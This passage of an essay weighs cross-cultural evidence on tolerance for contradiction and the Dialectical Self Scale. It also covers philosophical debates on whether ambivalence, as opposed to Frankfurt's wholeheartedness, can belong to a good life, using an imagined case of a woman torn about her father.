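A broader challenge came from Mercier, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*. They tested other interpretations of two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments and added a new experiment. Neither the old tasks nor the new one produced the expected difference between the Chinese and French participants, who behaved much alike. Mercier and colleagues add that others had already failed to replicate the findings. Because the Western participants were French, the results leave open that Americans are unusual. But that would do little to support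 a theory that rests on the heritage of Aristotle, since the French share it.

In *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, Van der Henst compared how Japanese and French participants responded when someone else's view contradicted their own. Both groups gave more weight to their own view. Van der Henst had predicted this on evolutionary grounds, since anyone who takes information from others needs some protection against being deceived. Peng and Nisbett's students were judging printed findings in which they had no stake, so a Chinese reader could look for a middle way between two articles and still favour her own view when a neighbour disagreed with her.

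Peng, Spencer-Rodgers and Williams judge the record more favourably. Their review, *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), holds that a substantial body of research has replicated and extended the core finding. They describe that finding broadly, as a difference in how far people see the world as contradictory and always changing. People can differ in that outlook even if they handle two conflicting articles in the same way, so the review and the failed replications may both be right.

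More recent work is more relevant to the outlook than to the original tasks. The 2026 analysis by Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues used the Dialectical Self Scale, not proverbs or conflicting findings. According to Setionago, East Asian countries scored highest in it. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, 2025) reports research on attribution, dialectical thinking and self-concept. If young people in China now draw on two cultures, as its title states, the Beijing students of the 1990s may be a poor guide to Beijing students today.

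### From a local ideal to a parochial standard

The cultural psychologists' case against the unified self can be put as an argument:

- People in some cultures prize a unified self much less than people in others do.
- The theories that make a unified self a mark of health come from a culture that prizes it.
- So anyone who uses those theories to judge people everywhere is imposing a local ideal.

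The claim that cultures differ is empirical. Markus and Kitayama make it plausible for consistency in different company and for showing one's feelings, though much of their evidence consists of other scholars' descriptions of Japan. Matsumoto argued in 1999 that the assumptions behind their theory had little, if any, empirical support. The anthropologist Melford Spiro also doubted the theory. In *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar"*, he warned against inferring what individuals think of themselves from the official ideas of their culture. A Japanese teacher, for example, may praise flexibility in class but long to be the same woman at home and at work. Spiro thought dividing selves into Western and non-Western was far too crude.

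Markus and Kitayama's scheme also combines traits that can occur separately. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Beyond East and West Differences* lists consistency and self-reliance as separate dimensions among the seven that Vignoles and colleagues arrived at. A community may therefore value self-reliance without caring much whether people are the same in all company. Evidence that a culture is individualistic does not show that it prizes a unified self.

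The claim about where the theories come from is also empirical, and it is largely true of the psychologists. But Peng and Nisbett describe a Western line of research, begun by Klaus Riegel and Michael Basseches, which holds that adults accept contradiction more readily as they grow older and counts this as development. Frankfurt drew on Spinoza, and thinkers in China or Japan may have praised an undivided mind for reasons of their own.

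Even if both empirical claims are true, the conclusion does not follow. Germ theory came from nineteenth-century Europe, but that does not make it parochial to boil water in Osaka. The argument needs a further step to connect where the ideal came from with whether it is a suitable standard.

One such step is to say that these writers believed in the unified self only because the people around them did. This objection has some force against Erikson and Jourard, who drew general conclusions about health from a narrow range of people. It has less force against Frankfurt, who argues that ambivalence defeats itself, because a critic can judge that argument without considering his cultural background.

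A more promising argument is that unity benefits people only where others reward it. An American who behaves differently with everyone may be distrusted, while a Japanese woman who never adjusts may become isolated. Each would then have reason to live up to the ideal of her own culture. The psychologist Eunkook Suh has tested a claim of this kind by comparing Koreans with Americans. Even if it holds for how people behave around others, it would have to be shown separately for what they want, since other people can see whether someone is quiet but not whether she has conflicting desires.

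Peng and Nisbett do not take either of these steps. Asked whether the Chinese or the American way of dealing with contradiction is better, they answer "it depends" on the task. They cite the psychologist Paul Baltes's suggestion that logical argument may serve best in science and dialectical thinking in dealings between people. This advice applies to both groups, since it would have Americans look harder for compromise in a family quarrel and Chinese students look harder for the weak point in a scientific claim.

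The objection can also rest on Hana's own ideals instead of her culture's. This version is the easiest to defend, but it doesn't depend on the cross-cultural evidence. Markus and Kitayama point out that artists in Japan, like artists in America, may describe themselves as nonconformists. Even if Hana came from Osaka, she might want to be of one mind, and it would be unkind to tell her that the wish is Western.

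## The case that ambivalence can belong to a good life anywhere

Hana may want to be of one mind because she is tired of lying awake, or because she is afraid of something she has noticed in herself. The philosopher J. David Velleman suspects that this kind of fear explains much of the appeal of Frankfurt's ideal. He is one of several philosophers who reject wholeheartedness as a general ideal for reasons that don't depend on any difference between East and West.

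Their arguments are easier to compare on a single imaginary case. Ruth has an elderly father who taught her to swim and sat up with her whenever she was ill. He also drank away the money her grandmother had left for her studies. Now he is sober and has asked to move in with her. Ruth loves him and resents him, with good reason for both, and she regards both feelings as her own. She wants to have dinner with him every evening, and she also wants never to open the door to him again.

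### The wish to be of one mind

*Identification and Identity* (Velleman, 2001) discusses Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who loved his father desperately and hated him violently. He repeatedly did things and then undid them, or thought something and then contradicted it. Freud wrote of a battle between love and hate that had split the man's personality. He blamed the illness on how the man dealt with his hatred, which was to acknowledge only his love, whereas Frankfurt treats ambivalence itself as a disease. The man often had thoughts of harm coming to his father, but insisted that they were only "trains of thought" and not wishes. When he first told Freud the hostile thought at the centre of the case, he broke off to say that such thoughts were entirely foreign to him. He turned his hostility on Freud and on himself.

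The Rat Man had therefore done something close to what Frankfurt recommends, which is to treat the unwelcome desire as an outlaw. Velleman grants that Frankfurt wants people to reject such a desire knowingly, whereas the Rat Man hid its meaning from himself. But Velleman doubts that an open rejection would have been much healthier, and thinks the man should have accepted that he was ambivalent about his father. Here Velleman relies more on common sense than on Freud's theory. People who are angry with someone they love do best to let the anger mix with their other feelings about that person. Anger kept apart from those feelings doesn't soften, and it may come out later as an impulsive act.

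On this view, if Ruth disowned her resentment, she would lose her chance of taming it. Velleman compares this defence to the behaviour of Sartre's café waiter, who plays at being only a waiter, just as Ruth could play at being only a loving daughter. He thinks people try this because they fear that their hostility will destroy their love, and they would be comforted to believe that the love is part of their nature and therefore safe.

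Frankfurt's later work encourages that belief. He argues that some of the things people care about define who they are, so they cannot betray those things and remain the same person. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who had to sacrifice either his daughter or the army he led. Frankfurt says that the man Agamemnon had been no longer exists after the choice, and that such tragedies rarely have sequels. Velleman replies that Agamemnon's story does continue, because he survives the choice and is later murdered by his wife.

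Velleman claims only that people's attraction to the ideal of wholeheartedness is poor evidence that it is right. His account of why they want to be wholehearted does not refute the ideal, because frightened people sometimes wish for things that would be good for them, as sick people wish for health. The Rat Man is also only one patient, and we know him through Freud's interpretation.

Frankfurt's defenders can also welcome the remedy. If Ruth lets her anger mix with her love for long enough, she may come to feel a sorrow about her father that includes both, and she could be undivided in that sorrow.

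### Responding to both sets of reasons

Coates (2023), in *In Praise of Ambivalence*, sets out three charges against ambivalence from a tradition that runs from Plato and Augustine to Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard:

- Ambivalent people cannot settle their wills in the way that autonomy requires.
- They cannot fully affirm their lives and choices, which deprives them of a source of meaning.
- They act in self-defeating ways, and so without integrity.

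Coates answers that a person's will works well when it responds properly to the reasons there are. Ruth has reasons on both sides, because her father was kind and also did harm. If she stopped feeling the force of either, she would be less responsive to the facts about him, which on this view would be a defect in her will.

Coates accepts that some conflicts call for a firm resolution. A husband who still has feelings for a former mistress should take a stand against them, but this is partly because it is wrong to cheat on one's wife. Ruth, by contrast, is morally free to take her father in or refuse him. She has to decide, but she will still have reason to feel drawn to the option she turned down. Coates also reads Agamemnon's story differently from Frankfurt. For Coates, the horror is that Agamemnon, once he has decided to kill his daughter, wholeheartedly endorses the decision.

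Frankfurt's defenders can accept most of this. A wholehearted person can still feel regret, and Agamemnon could have been wholehearted about the killing while feeling grief and horror. To count against Frankfurt, the argument must show that Ruth should keep siding with the option she turned down, and it isn't obvious that responding well to a reason requires this. For example, a judge may feel the full force of a plea for mercy and still have no doubts about the sentence she passes.

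Feldman and Hazlett come closer to closing this gap in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, where they argue that ambivalence can be appropriate. For Ruth, this would mean that wanting her father near and wanting him gone can both fit the man he is, and that she can reasonably leave the matter unresolved.

In their earlier defence of ambivalence, Feldman and Hazlett argue that one exception doesn't refute an ideal, but an identifiable pattern of exceptions does. Driving on the right is safer on most of the world's roads, but it is bad advice for all roads because it fails throughout the United Kingdom. Feldman and Hazlett think romantic ambivalence is a similar pattern. Sergio has fun with David but can't decide whether he loves him, because David groans whenever Sergio analyses the television shows they both enjoy. If Sergio could become wholehearted only by leaving David,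 and would then be unbearably lonely, he is better off staying ambivalent.

The example compares staying torn with only one way of resolving the conflict. Sergio might be happier still if he came to love David without reservation. The case does show that people shouldn't end their ambivalence regardless of what they would lose, and Frankfurt concedes that it is sometimes only reasonable to be drawn in several directions at once.

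Marino (2011), in *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self*, denies that people are irrational, or undermine themselves, when they value things that cannot exist together. Ruth may value both forgiving people completely and holding them to account. If she gave up one of these values because they conflict, she would lose something she cares about without becoming more rational. But Frankfurt doesn't ask her to give up either value, since she could rank them, like the man in his example who prefers the concert but is content with the film.

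Ruth may also be able to act on both sides of her ambivalence at once, a possibility that *A Plea for Ambivalence* (Rorty 2009) recognizes. She could cook her father lunch every Sunday and refuse to give him a key. If she disowned her resentment, she would have no reason to refuse him the key, and if she disowned her love, she would not cook the lunch. But a defender of wholeheartedness can again say that Ruth may support the whole arrangement with an undivided will.

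Forgiveness may be harder to fit into the ideal. Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, builds on Velleman's discussion and argues that an important variety of forgiveness, of others and of oneself, contains an ambivalence that wholeheartedness cannot easily accommodate. This might apply to Ruth. To forgive her father, she must still see what he did as wrong, since otherwise there would be nothing to forgive. Davenport replied that the criticism does not apply to the best version of Frankfurt's view. The reply is plausible if forgiving means giving up a grievance while still judging that it was justified, because someone can do both without being ambivalent.

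### Living on both sides

Gunnarsson (2014), in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation*, thinks that most of these critics have conceded too much. He takes his example from *Donnie Brasco*, a film about an FBI agent who infiltrates the Mafia under that name and comes to value his friendships there and the life of a criminal. Gunnarsson imagines that Brasco tries to judge which life is better, all things considered, and fails. He can't even conclude that the two are equally good. Each life also works against the values that the other promotes, so the conflict isn't just a matter of time or distance. Gunnarsson describes five ways in which Brasco could respond:

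- Rejection: he chooses one life, and the attractions of the other no longer count for him.
- Transformation: he finds a third way of life that keeps something of both, and embraces it wholeheartedly.
- Residual ambivalence: he chooses one life or a compromise, but feels what he has given up as a loss.
- Division: he leads both lives separately and stops asking which is better.
- Radical ambivalence: he leads both lives and keeps asking.

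Gunnarsson defends radical ambivalence. His example is Brasco, who is a criminal in New York at weekends and a policeman in Berlin on workdays, so what he does in one city doesn't undo what he does in the other. Brasco can make an arrest without hesitating and return to his deliberations when the street is quiet.

Frankfurt calls ambivalence a form of self-betrayal. Gunnarsson replies that if this is true by definition, it is uninteresting. If it means that ambivalent people always defeat their own actions, Brasco is a counterexample. If it means that they are not true to themselves, whether it is correct depends on who they are. Brasco has embraced two ways of life and is determined to find out which is right. If he dropped either, settled for a compromise or stopped asking, he would be giving up part of himself. Ruth would also be giving up part of herself if she disowned her love or her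 resentment, assuming that both belong to who she is.

Gunnarsson claims only that some ambivalent people can be true to themselves in no other way. Someone who, underneath, strongly prefers one of the two lives would not be true to himself by leading both. Gunnarsson also says that radical ambivalence is a kind of alienation from oneself, and leaves open whether it is moral or makes for a good life. Ambivalence can also affect other people. If Ruth took her father in every winter and shut him out every summer while she made up her mind, he could reasonably complain.

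Gunnarsson holds that Velleman, Marino and several other recent critics of Frankfurt defend only residual ambivalence. If he is right, they are closer to Frankfurt than they seem. Gunnarsson takes wholeheartedness to mean that the rejected considerations no longer count for the person at all. But Frankfurt's concert-goer, who prefers the concert to a film, still wants to see the film. If wholehearted people may keep such wishes, they may also feel a loss when those wishes go unmet. Much of the dispute is then about how much regret a resolved person may feel.

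### Plural selves within the West

María Lugones, a philosopher in the United States who grew up in Argentina, defended a plural self by drawing on her own life between cultures. She considered herself playful but found that in some company she was not playful at all. In *Playfulness, "World"-Travelling, and Loving Perception* (1987) she concluded that she was playful in some "worlds" and not in others, and that she didn't have to choose one as the truth about her. A world in her sense is a community, large or small, with its own way of seeing the people in it. Women of colour in the United States often have to travel between worlds, some of them hostile, but Lugones thought this travelling was a valuable skill that people could also use lovingly.

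Her main example is her own mother, whom she failed to love as a young woman and did not want to resemble. She came to love her by entering her mother's world and seeing how both of them looked from there. Ruth might try to see her father's drinking years as he saw them, but she would have little reason to try if she had disowned her love for him.

Lugones's example of playfulness concerns traits, however, and she could be playful in one place and serious in another while being settled about what she wanted. Gloria Anzaldúa, a poet and essayist from a Mexican American family in south Texas, wrote more directly about conflicting values. In *Borderlands/La Frontera* (1987) she describes the "new mestiza", a woman of mixed heritage whose cultures make incompatible demands on her. At first this causes an inner war, but in time the woman learns to tolerate contradiction, and her ambivalence gives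 rise to what Anzaldúa calls mestiza consciousness. Anzaldúa herself was loyal to the culture she grew up in and angry at how it treated women. If she had disowned the anger, she would have lost her defence against that treatment.

Anzaldúa's account is less opposed to wholeheartedness than it looks. Her mestiza sorts through what she has inherited and breaks with the traditions that oppress her. Her new consciousness is also a synthesis, similar to what Gunnarsson calls transformation. Frankfurt could say that she ends up wholehearted. But she gets there by enduring contradiction, and being made to take sides early would have cut that process short.

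Lugones and Anzaldúa show that people within Western societies dispute the ideal of a unified self. This is consistent with Markus and Kitayama, who suspected that their description of Americans best fits White, middle-class men. But some of those men disputed the ideal too. Walt Whitman, in lines that Feldman and Hazlett use as an epigraph, asks whether he contradicts himself and answers that he does: "I am large, I contain multitudes." Even Erikson, who praised inner sameness, wrote in a passage that Velleman quotes, "To have the courage of one's diversity is a sign of wholeness."

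### Wholehearted about keeping both

Suppose Ruth tells a friend that she intends to go on both loving and resenting her father, and that she has no doubts about this. Frankfurt's defenders could still call her wholehearted, as they could the daughter who could not forgive her dead father's drinking and most of the other people described above. Whether this reply works depends on what the person has settled.

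Ruth loves the man who sat up with her, and she resents what he did with the money. She may have decided that he will live in the flat downstairs and that she won't lend him anything. When the resentment flares up, she may neither wish it gone nor reconsider the decision. In that case the reply succeeds, because the things she now wants are compatible, even though they are in tension. Calling her wholehearted is also informative, since she might never have reached this state.

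But Ruth may not have resolved the conflict. She wants her father in her house and wants to keep him out, she sides with both wishes, and she accepts being torn. Someone could still call her wholehearted about being torn, but that would make the ideal trivial, because no contented person could then count as divided. Anyone who replies this way also gives up Frankfurt's argument from self-defeat, which applies to Ruth whether or not she is at peace.

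Critics can make their own claim trivial too, by counting every regret as ambivalence. Almost everyone would then be ambivalent, and Frankfurt never denied that resolved people have regrets.

Brasco is a harder case because he is wholehearted about something definite. He is determined to find out which life is right for him, and he could give up the search. But his commitment to the search doesn't settle which life he favors. If it makes him wholehearted, so is anyone resolved to keep thinking about a question that divides her, including Hana if she intends to keep weighing the job offer until it expires.

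Frankfurt has a way to keep the ideal from becoming trivial. Gunnarsson notes that Frankfurt allows people who cannot overcome their ambivalence to respond to it in other ways, but only as a second best. On this view, Ruth lacks something if she is still torn, even when she is at peace. That claim could be false. Supporting it would require showing that people like her fare worse than people who have taken a side, and that they do so because of the division itself rather than the kind of father who causes it.

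## Whether East Asian samples hold more contradictory views of themselves

To study how people fare with unresolved contradictions, most psychologists have looked in East Asia for people who hold contradictory views of themselves. They typically ask students there and in North America to describe themselves, then count or score the descriptions that contradict each other. These measures cover a person's general view of herself, as when Hana calls herself both generous and selfish, not how she varies from role to role.

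"Culture and Self-Concept Flexibility" (Choi and Choi, 2002) reports an early comparison in which Koreans and Americans rated themselves on traits and on the opposites of those traits. The Koreans were less consistent, for instance describing themselves as outgoing but somewhat shy. Many people are outgoing with friends and shy with strangers, so statements that cannot both be true make a better test. Participants also rated statements of this kind about three pairs of values. For example, they rated "Equality is more important to me than ambition" and its reverse, each from −5 (disagree) to +5 (agree).

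Someone who rates a statement +3 should rate its opposite −3. Choi and Choi added the two ratings and ignored the sign, so perfectly consistent answers score 0 and full agreement with both statements scores 10. The Koreans scored higher than the Americans.

### Agreeing with a statement and its reverse

Some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content, and several surveys have found this habit more common in East Asia than in North America. Locke and Baik (2009), in *Does an Acquiescent Response Style Explain Why Koreans are Less Consistent*, point out that the habit produces contradictions by chance. Suppose people answer yes or no to each statement without comparing it with the others. Someone who says yes half the time will give the same answer to a statement and its reverse on half the pairs. Someone who says yes three-quarters of the time will do so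 on about 63% of them, mostly by saying yes twice, and will look more contradictory only because they say yes more often.

Locke and Baik repeated Choi and Choi's test with 24 pairs of values instead of three, on students at the University of Idaho and at Hansung University in South Korea. They dropped five people who seemed to have answered at random, which left 60 Americans and 52 Koreans. They used how often each student chose each point on the scale to calculate the score that student would get if answers to a statement and its reverse were unrelated. They then checked whether the Koreans were still less consistent after allowing for this.

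The Korean participants averaged 1.68 on the inconsistency score and the Americans 1.31. Locke and Baik estimated that the habit of agreeing with statements accounted for about half of that gap. Nationality explained only 3% of the remaining variation between people, and Locke and Baik warned that differences this small might not replicate with other samples or items.

Both averages are also close to the consistent end of a scale that runs to 10. Locke and Baik calculated the correlation between each student's ratings of the statements and her ratings of their reverses, where −1 would mean perfect consistency. The Americans averaged −.76 and the Koreans −.65. So a Korean student who said that wisdom mattered more to her than pleasure usually later denied that pleasure mattered more than wisdom. When she didn't, she may have cared about the two almost equally and leaned the other way a few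 minutes later.

### Statements beginning "I am not"

People filling in a rating scale respond to a researcher's words, and they might describe themselves quite differently in their own. In the first of five studies in "The Dialectical Self-Concept", Spencer-Rodgers, Boucher and colleagues (2009) therefore asked 95 Chinese and 97 Euro-American participants to write descriptions of themselves. Contradictory statements made up 17.4% of what the Chinese participants wrote and 4.9% of what the Euro-Americans wrote.

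Most of this large difference came from statements of the form "I am not X", which made up 12.7% of the Chinese participants' descriptions and 2.3% of the Euro-Americans'. Without them, the original figures fall to 4.7% and 2.6%.

The statement "I am not lazy" contains no contradiction, though a researcher might understandably count it as a sign of dialectical thinking, since the writer has laziness in mind while describing herself as something else. If Hana writes "I am not a good cook", her self-view is contradictory only if she also writes, or believes, that she is a good cook. People may have other reasons to describe themselves by what they are not. One is modesty, because "I am not clever" is a common way of being humble. Another may be the Chinese language, in which speakers often form a mild opposite by putting "not" before an adjective, as in *bu gao* ("not tall"), where an English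 speaker might say "short". I would therefore put more weight on the smaller difference, which is still almost two to one.

### A formula that rewards the middle of the scale

In their second study, Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues scored the inconsistency between a person's ratings on two opposed traits as (2S + 1) / (S + L + 2), where S is the smaller rating and L is the larger. Suppose Hana, using a scale from 1 to 7, gives herself 5 for "generous" and 3 for "selfish". Her score is (6 + 1) / (3 + 5 + 2), or 0.70. A friend who gives herself 6 and 2 scores (4 + 1) / (2 + 6 + 2), or 0.50. Hana's higher score means that she holds the more contradictory view of herself, which seems right, because she gave her weaker trait a 3 and her friend gave hers a 2.

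It gives odder results for other answers. A woman who marks 4 for both traits because she finds the question hard to answer scores 0.90. A woman who marks 7 for both, claiming to be extremely generous and extremely selfish, scores only slightly more, about 0.94. Even someone who marks 1 for both, and so denies being either, scores 0.75, more than Hana does.

People from different cultures use the middle of a scale to different degrees. *Cultural Differences in Response Styles* (Hamamura, Heine and Paulhus, 2008) compared 4,835 people's answers to ten questions about self-esteem, each with five possible answers. Japanese students picked the middle answer 2.7 times out of ten on average. North Americans of East Asian heritage picked it about twice, and those of European heritage 1.2 times. The Japanese students also scored as by far the most ambivalent, measured by how little their agreement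 with favourable statements about themselves differed from their agreement with unfavourable ones.

Hamamura and colleagues did not trust that result. A cautious student who always marks the middle of the questionnaire's scale will look ambivalent even if she has no mixed feelings about herself. Low self-esteem has a similar effect, because the Japanese average was 31.1, close to the midpoint of 30, while the European-heritage average was 39.6.

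Choi and Choi's way of scoring values does not have this weakness. Someone who gives 0 to both a statement and its reverse counts as perfectly consistent, so a preference for the midpoint would have made the Koreans look more consistent than they were. This makes the small difference that remained in Locke and Baik's study more credible.

### Modesty

Many pairs of opposed traits set a good quality against a bad one, so modest people will score as contradictory on them whether or not they see themselves that way. An immodest woman might rate herself 6 for "generous" and 2 for "selfish", which the formula scores as 0.50. If a modest woman with the same character moves each answer one point, to 5 and 3, she scores 0.70.

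The groups differ in modesty. Heine and Hamamura (2007) pooled cross-cultural studies of self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself in a flattering light. Across 91 comparisons, Western samples self-enhanced more than East Asian ones by an average of 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large difference.

Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling for how self-critical their participants were. The gap between East Asians and Euro-Americans on the questionnaire then disappeared, but a gap remained on a timed task meant to measure how readily opposed descriptions of oneself come to mind together. Modesty should affect this task less, since people can tone down an answer more easily than they can control how quickly they give it.

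The timed result is therefore the better evidence. *The dialectical self* (2018), a review chapter, holds that the cultural difference appears in implicit responses, which people don't deliberately shape, as well as in what they say about themselves. But opposites can come readily to mind without a person believing both. Asked whether she is generous, Hana may at once think of times she was selfish and still conclude that she is generous on the whole.

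Hamamura and colleagues asked students at the University of British Columbia, 72 who spoke a European language at home and 86 who spoke an East Asian language at home, to rate themselves on 75 adjectives. They then kept only the 26 adjectives on which the two groups gave the same average rating, so modesty could no longer explain a difference. The East Asian group still gave more ambivalent answers, by about a third of a standard deviation. But when the researchers also adjusted for how often each student chose the middle answer, the link between background and ambivalence was no longer statistically significant (r = .11). They attributed this to having only two groups to compare, and a sample of 158 could easily miss an effect of that size.

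These adjustments may also remove real differences in how people see themselves. A person who expects good things to have a bad side will tend to criticize herself and choose middle answers, and both habits may be part of how she sees herself. In 2004 Spencer-Rodgers, Peng and colleagues had already interpreted Chinese self-esteem this way, as mixed rather than low. Hamamura and colleagues likewise warn against adjusting for answering habits without thought. If a student marks 4 because she sees both sides of herself, her answer should count as a sign of a contradictory self-view, and if she marks 4 to be polite, it shouldn't, but a statistical adjustment treats both answers alike.

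### The Dialectical Self Scale in 19 nations

Researchers who use the Dialectical Self Scale avoid some of these difficulties by asking people directly whether they hold conflicting beliefs and change from one setting to another, instead of looking for contradictions in their answers. The largest single survey is the one of 3,797 students described earlier, which Zell, Su and colleagues carried out between 2006 and 2008 and reported in *Cultural Differences in Attitudes Toward Action and Inaction* (2013). The table gives the average score, from 1 to 7, in 12 of the 19 samples, and the scale's reliability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely answers to its items are related.

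| Sample | Students | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 155 | 4.20 | .73 |
| Japan | 172 | 4.19 | .77 |
| Mainland China | 288 | 4.11 | .68 |
| Singapore | 306 | 3.93 | .80 |
| England | 40 | 3.92 | .82 |
| Norway | 53 | 3.84 | .81 |
| Philippines | 150 | 3.80 | .71 |
| Switzerland | 302 | 3.73 | .78 |
| United States | 237 | 3.54 | .84 |
| Italy | 189 | 3.48 | .80 |
| Turkey | 382 | 3.43 | .79 |
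| Guatemala | 179 | 3.31 | .79 |

The four East Asian samples scored highest, as Zell and colleagues had predicted from the influence of Buddhism, Daoism and Confucianism. Together they averaged 4.08, compared with 3.57 for the other fifteen, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. A randomly chosen East Asian student would score higher than a randomly chosen student from the other samples about three times in four.

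Still, 4 is the middle of the scale. The average student in Tokyo or Guangzhou was about neutral on whether they were full of contradictions, while the average student in Florida, where the American sample came from, mildly rejected the description. Calling one group contradictory and the other consistent exaggerates both positions.

The West is also less uniform than the theory implies. English students scored almost the same as Singaporeans, and closer to students in Hong Kong than to those in the United States. This could be an accident of the sample, which had only 40 English participants, nine in ten of them women. The Norwegian sample was nearly as small. But *Dialectical Thinking and Attitudes toward Action Inaction Beyond East Asia* calls the English and Norwegian scores surprising and suggests the decline of religion as a partial explanation, since fundamentalist religion may encourage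 uncompromising attitudes.

A rough calculation suggests that answering habits did not produce the gap between East Asia and the United States. In the self-esteem data, Japanese students chose the middle answer about 15 percentage points more often than North Americans of European heritage. Changing that share of the American answers on the Dialectical Self Scale to the midpoint of 4 would raise the American average by less than a tenth of a point, whereas the gap between the American and Japanese samples was 0.65. Choosing the midpoint more often also could not raise an average above 4, and three of the East Asian samples averaged more than that.

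A habit of agreeing doesn't explain the gap much better. Some of the scale's items are reverse-scored, such as one stating that two opposing sides of an argument cannot both be right, so the effects of agreeing with everything partly cancel out. Locke and Baik's Korean participants agreed more than their American participants by only 0.15 points on an eleven-point scale, or about 0.09 on a seven-point scale. The habit may be stronger in other samples, but it would need to be several times stronger to account for the gap.

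However, people's descriptions of how contradictory they are may not match how contradictory their answers are. In the Vancouver study, students who scored higher on the Dialectical Self Scale gave somewhat more ambivalent ratings on the adjectives, but the correlation was only .29. Many students who said they were comfortable with contradiction did not contradict themselves much, and some who said they were consistent gave contradictory ratings.

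### Twenty-eight countries

In 2026, Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues pooled results on the scale from 28 countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong had the highest averages, according to Setionago. Hamm reports that many English-speaking countries were near the middle, and that Latin American countries such as Venezuela, Guatemala and Colombia tended to score low. People of Asian descent in North America also tended to score higher than other ethnic groups in the same countries.

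Most of the literature compares East Asians with Americans, but this ranking suggests that Americans are a poor choice to represent people who reject contradiction. In the 19-nation survey, students in Guatemala, Turkey and Italy all rejected contradiction more firmly than students in the United States, and six of the seven lowest averages came from outside the English-speaking world. This counts against the view that discomfort with contradiction is peculiarly American or a by-product of individualism. In the pooled data, a country's score was also unrelated to its collectivism. Zell and colleagues had found the same among individual students, with a correlation of .01 between dialecticism and a measure of individualism and collectivism.

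Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues looked for other explanations. Countries with stronger Buddhist traditions and a history of rice farming tended to have higher scores, while globalization, economic development and education were only weakly related to them. One theory is that rice farmers, who must share water and labour, learn to avoid quarrels by compromising. But Buddhism and rice farming are both common in East Asia, so it is difficult to tell from 28 countries whether either affects the scores or whether East Asia differs for some other reason.

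Scores within countries had hardly changed in two decades, and they did not vary with the average age of the participants or the share of women. Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues concluded that dialecticism is a "deeply rooted, stable, and core cultural mindset". These results give some reason to doubt that young people in China have moved towards the American pattern, at least as measured by the scale.

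They also cautioned against reading the results as a definitive ranking, because the samples were so uneven. Combining studies reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct a flaw that all the studies share. If the scale works differently in Korean and in Spanish, every study will have that problem.

### Whether the scale means the same everywhere

Zell and colleagues tested whether the scale had the same structure in all 19 samples and reported an excellent fit, which is evidence that answers to the different items are related in similar ways across countries. But this does not by itself establish that equally dialectical students in two countries would get the same average score. For that, researchers must also check that each item is equally easy to agree with in each language. For example, "I sometimes believe two things that contradict each other" may be a stronger admission in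 Spanish than in Japanese, depending on the word the translator chose for "contradict".

In Boucher and O'Dowd (2011), bilingual American college students of Chinese descent scored higher on the scale when they answered in Chinese than in English. Since the students had similar backgrounds whichever language they used, some of the difference between countries may come from the language of the questionnaire. Speaking Chinese may also bring out a more dialectical way of seeing oneself. *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons* similarly finds that how consistent bicultural people are is related to how well their two identities fit together, and that dialectical beliefs about the self help explain this link. Either way, a single score is a poor summary of a student who may answer differently at home and at university.

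Comparisons with other people can bias ratings in the opposite direction. Someone rating how often she changes has to decide what counts as often, and she probably judges by the people around her. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) called this the reference-group problem. If nearly everyone in Osaka adapts to whoever they are with, Hana may adapt a great deal, still consider herself ordinary, and mark 4. In Chicago she might mark 6. The scale would then understate the difference between the two cities.

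It also isn't clear that every high scorer has the same trait. Among Zell and colleagues' students, dialecticism correlated with neuroticism (r = .36), measured by items about being moody or easily upset. The Dialectical Self Scale includes statements about one's beliefs and behaviour often changing. A person might agree with them because she has a settled view that life is changeable, or because she has been unhappy lately and can't rely on her own moods. The correlation is moderate, so the scale measures more than neuroticism.

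### A habit of answering or a way of seeing oneself

Zell and colleagues had their students rate how good, useful and necessary action is, and then rate inaction the same way. Students who valued action more also tended to value inaction more in mainland China (a correlation of .61), but less in Turkey (−.31). Across the 19 samples, the correlation tended to be more positive where national scores on the Dialectical Self Scale were higher.

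Chio et al. (2021) found a comparable pattern when they pooled studies of self-compassion from 27 cultures. The usual questionnaire pairs kind attitudes towards oneself with opposing harsh ones, such as a sense of common humanity with a sense of isolation. In dialectical cultures, the kind and harsh parts were less closely related than elsewhere. One would expect this if people there find it less strange to be both kind and harsh to themselves.

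However, a habit of agreeing would produce the same patterns. People who agree with most statements will tend to endorse both action and inaction, which makes the correlation between the two more positive. Zell and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the reliability of their measures in each nation. Dialecticism still predicted the pattern almost as well. Reliability is only an indirect sign of how people answer, so the adjustment makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

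Hamamura and colleagues go further and argue that the answering habits come from dialectical thinking. In their Vancouver sample, the difference between the two groups in ambivalent and middling answers was no longer significant once they controlled for scores on the Dialectical Self Scale. On their interpretation, a student who keeps both sides of a question in mind will choose the middle and will accept both "outgoing" and "shy". But they measured everything at once, with questionnaires, so the analysis cannot show whether the thinking or the answering habits came first. They argue that the habits could not have raised the scores on the scale, since both groups averaged close to 4, the midpoint. That is a fair point against a preference for the middle as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a third cause, such as caution about committing oneself on paper.

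The best evidence that the cultural difference doesn't just reflect how people use rating scales comes from cases in which it disappears or reverses. A person who habitually marks the middle, or agrees with everything, should do so whatever she is describing. Yet in a 2007 study by Spencer-Rodgers, Williams and colleagues, Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to describe groups they did not belong to as consistent and cohesive. In another study, by Leu and colleagues (2010), East Asians reported more mixed feelings than North Americans about good events, but not about bad or mixed ones. These findings suggest that East Asian participants do see more contradiction in some things, including themselves.

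## How consistent people are across roles and over time in different countries

Psychologists measure consistency across roles separately from contradictions in a person's general self-view. Japanese students are unusually inconsistent across roles on nearly every measure. Chinese students mostly are not, although they are thought to share the same outlook, and neither are students in several countries that psychologists regard as collectivist.

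### How researchers score consistency across roles

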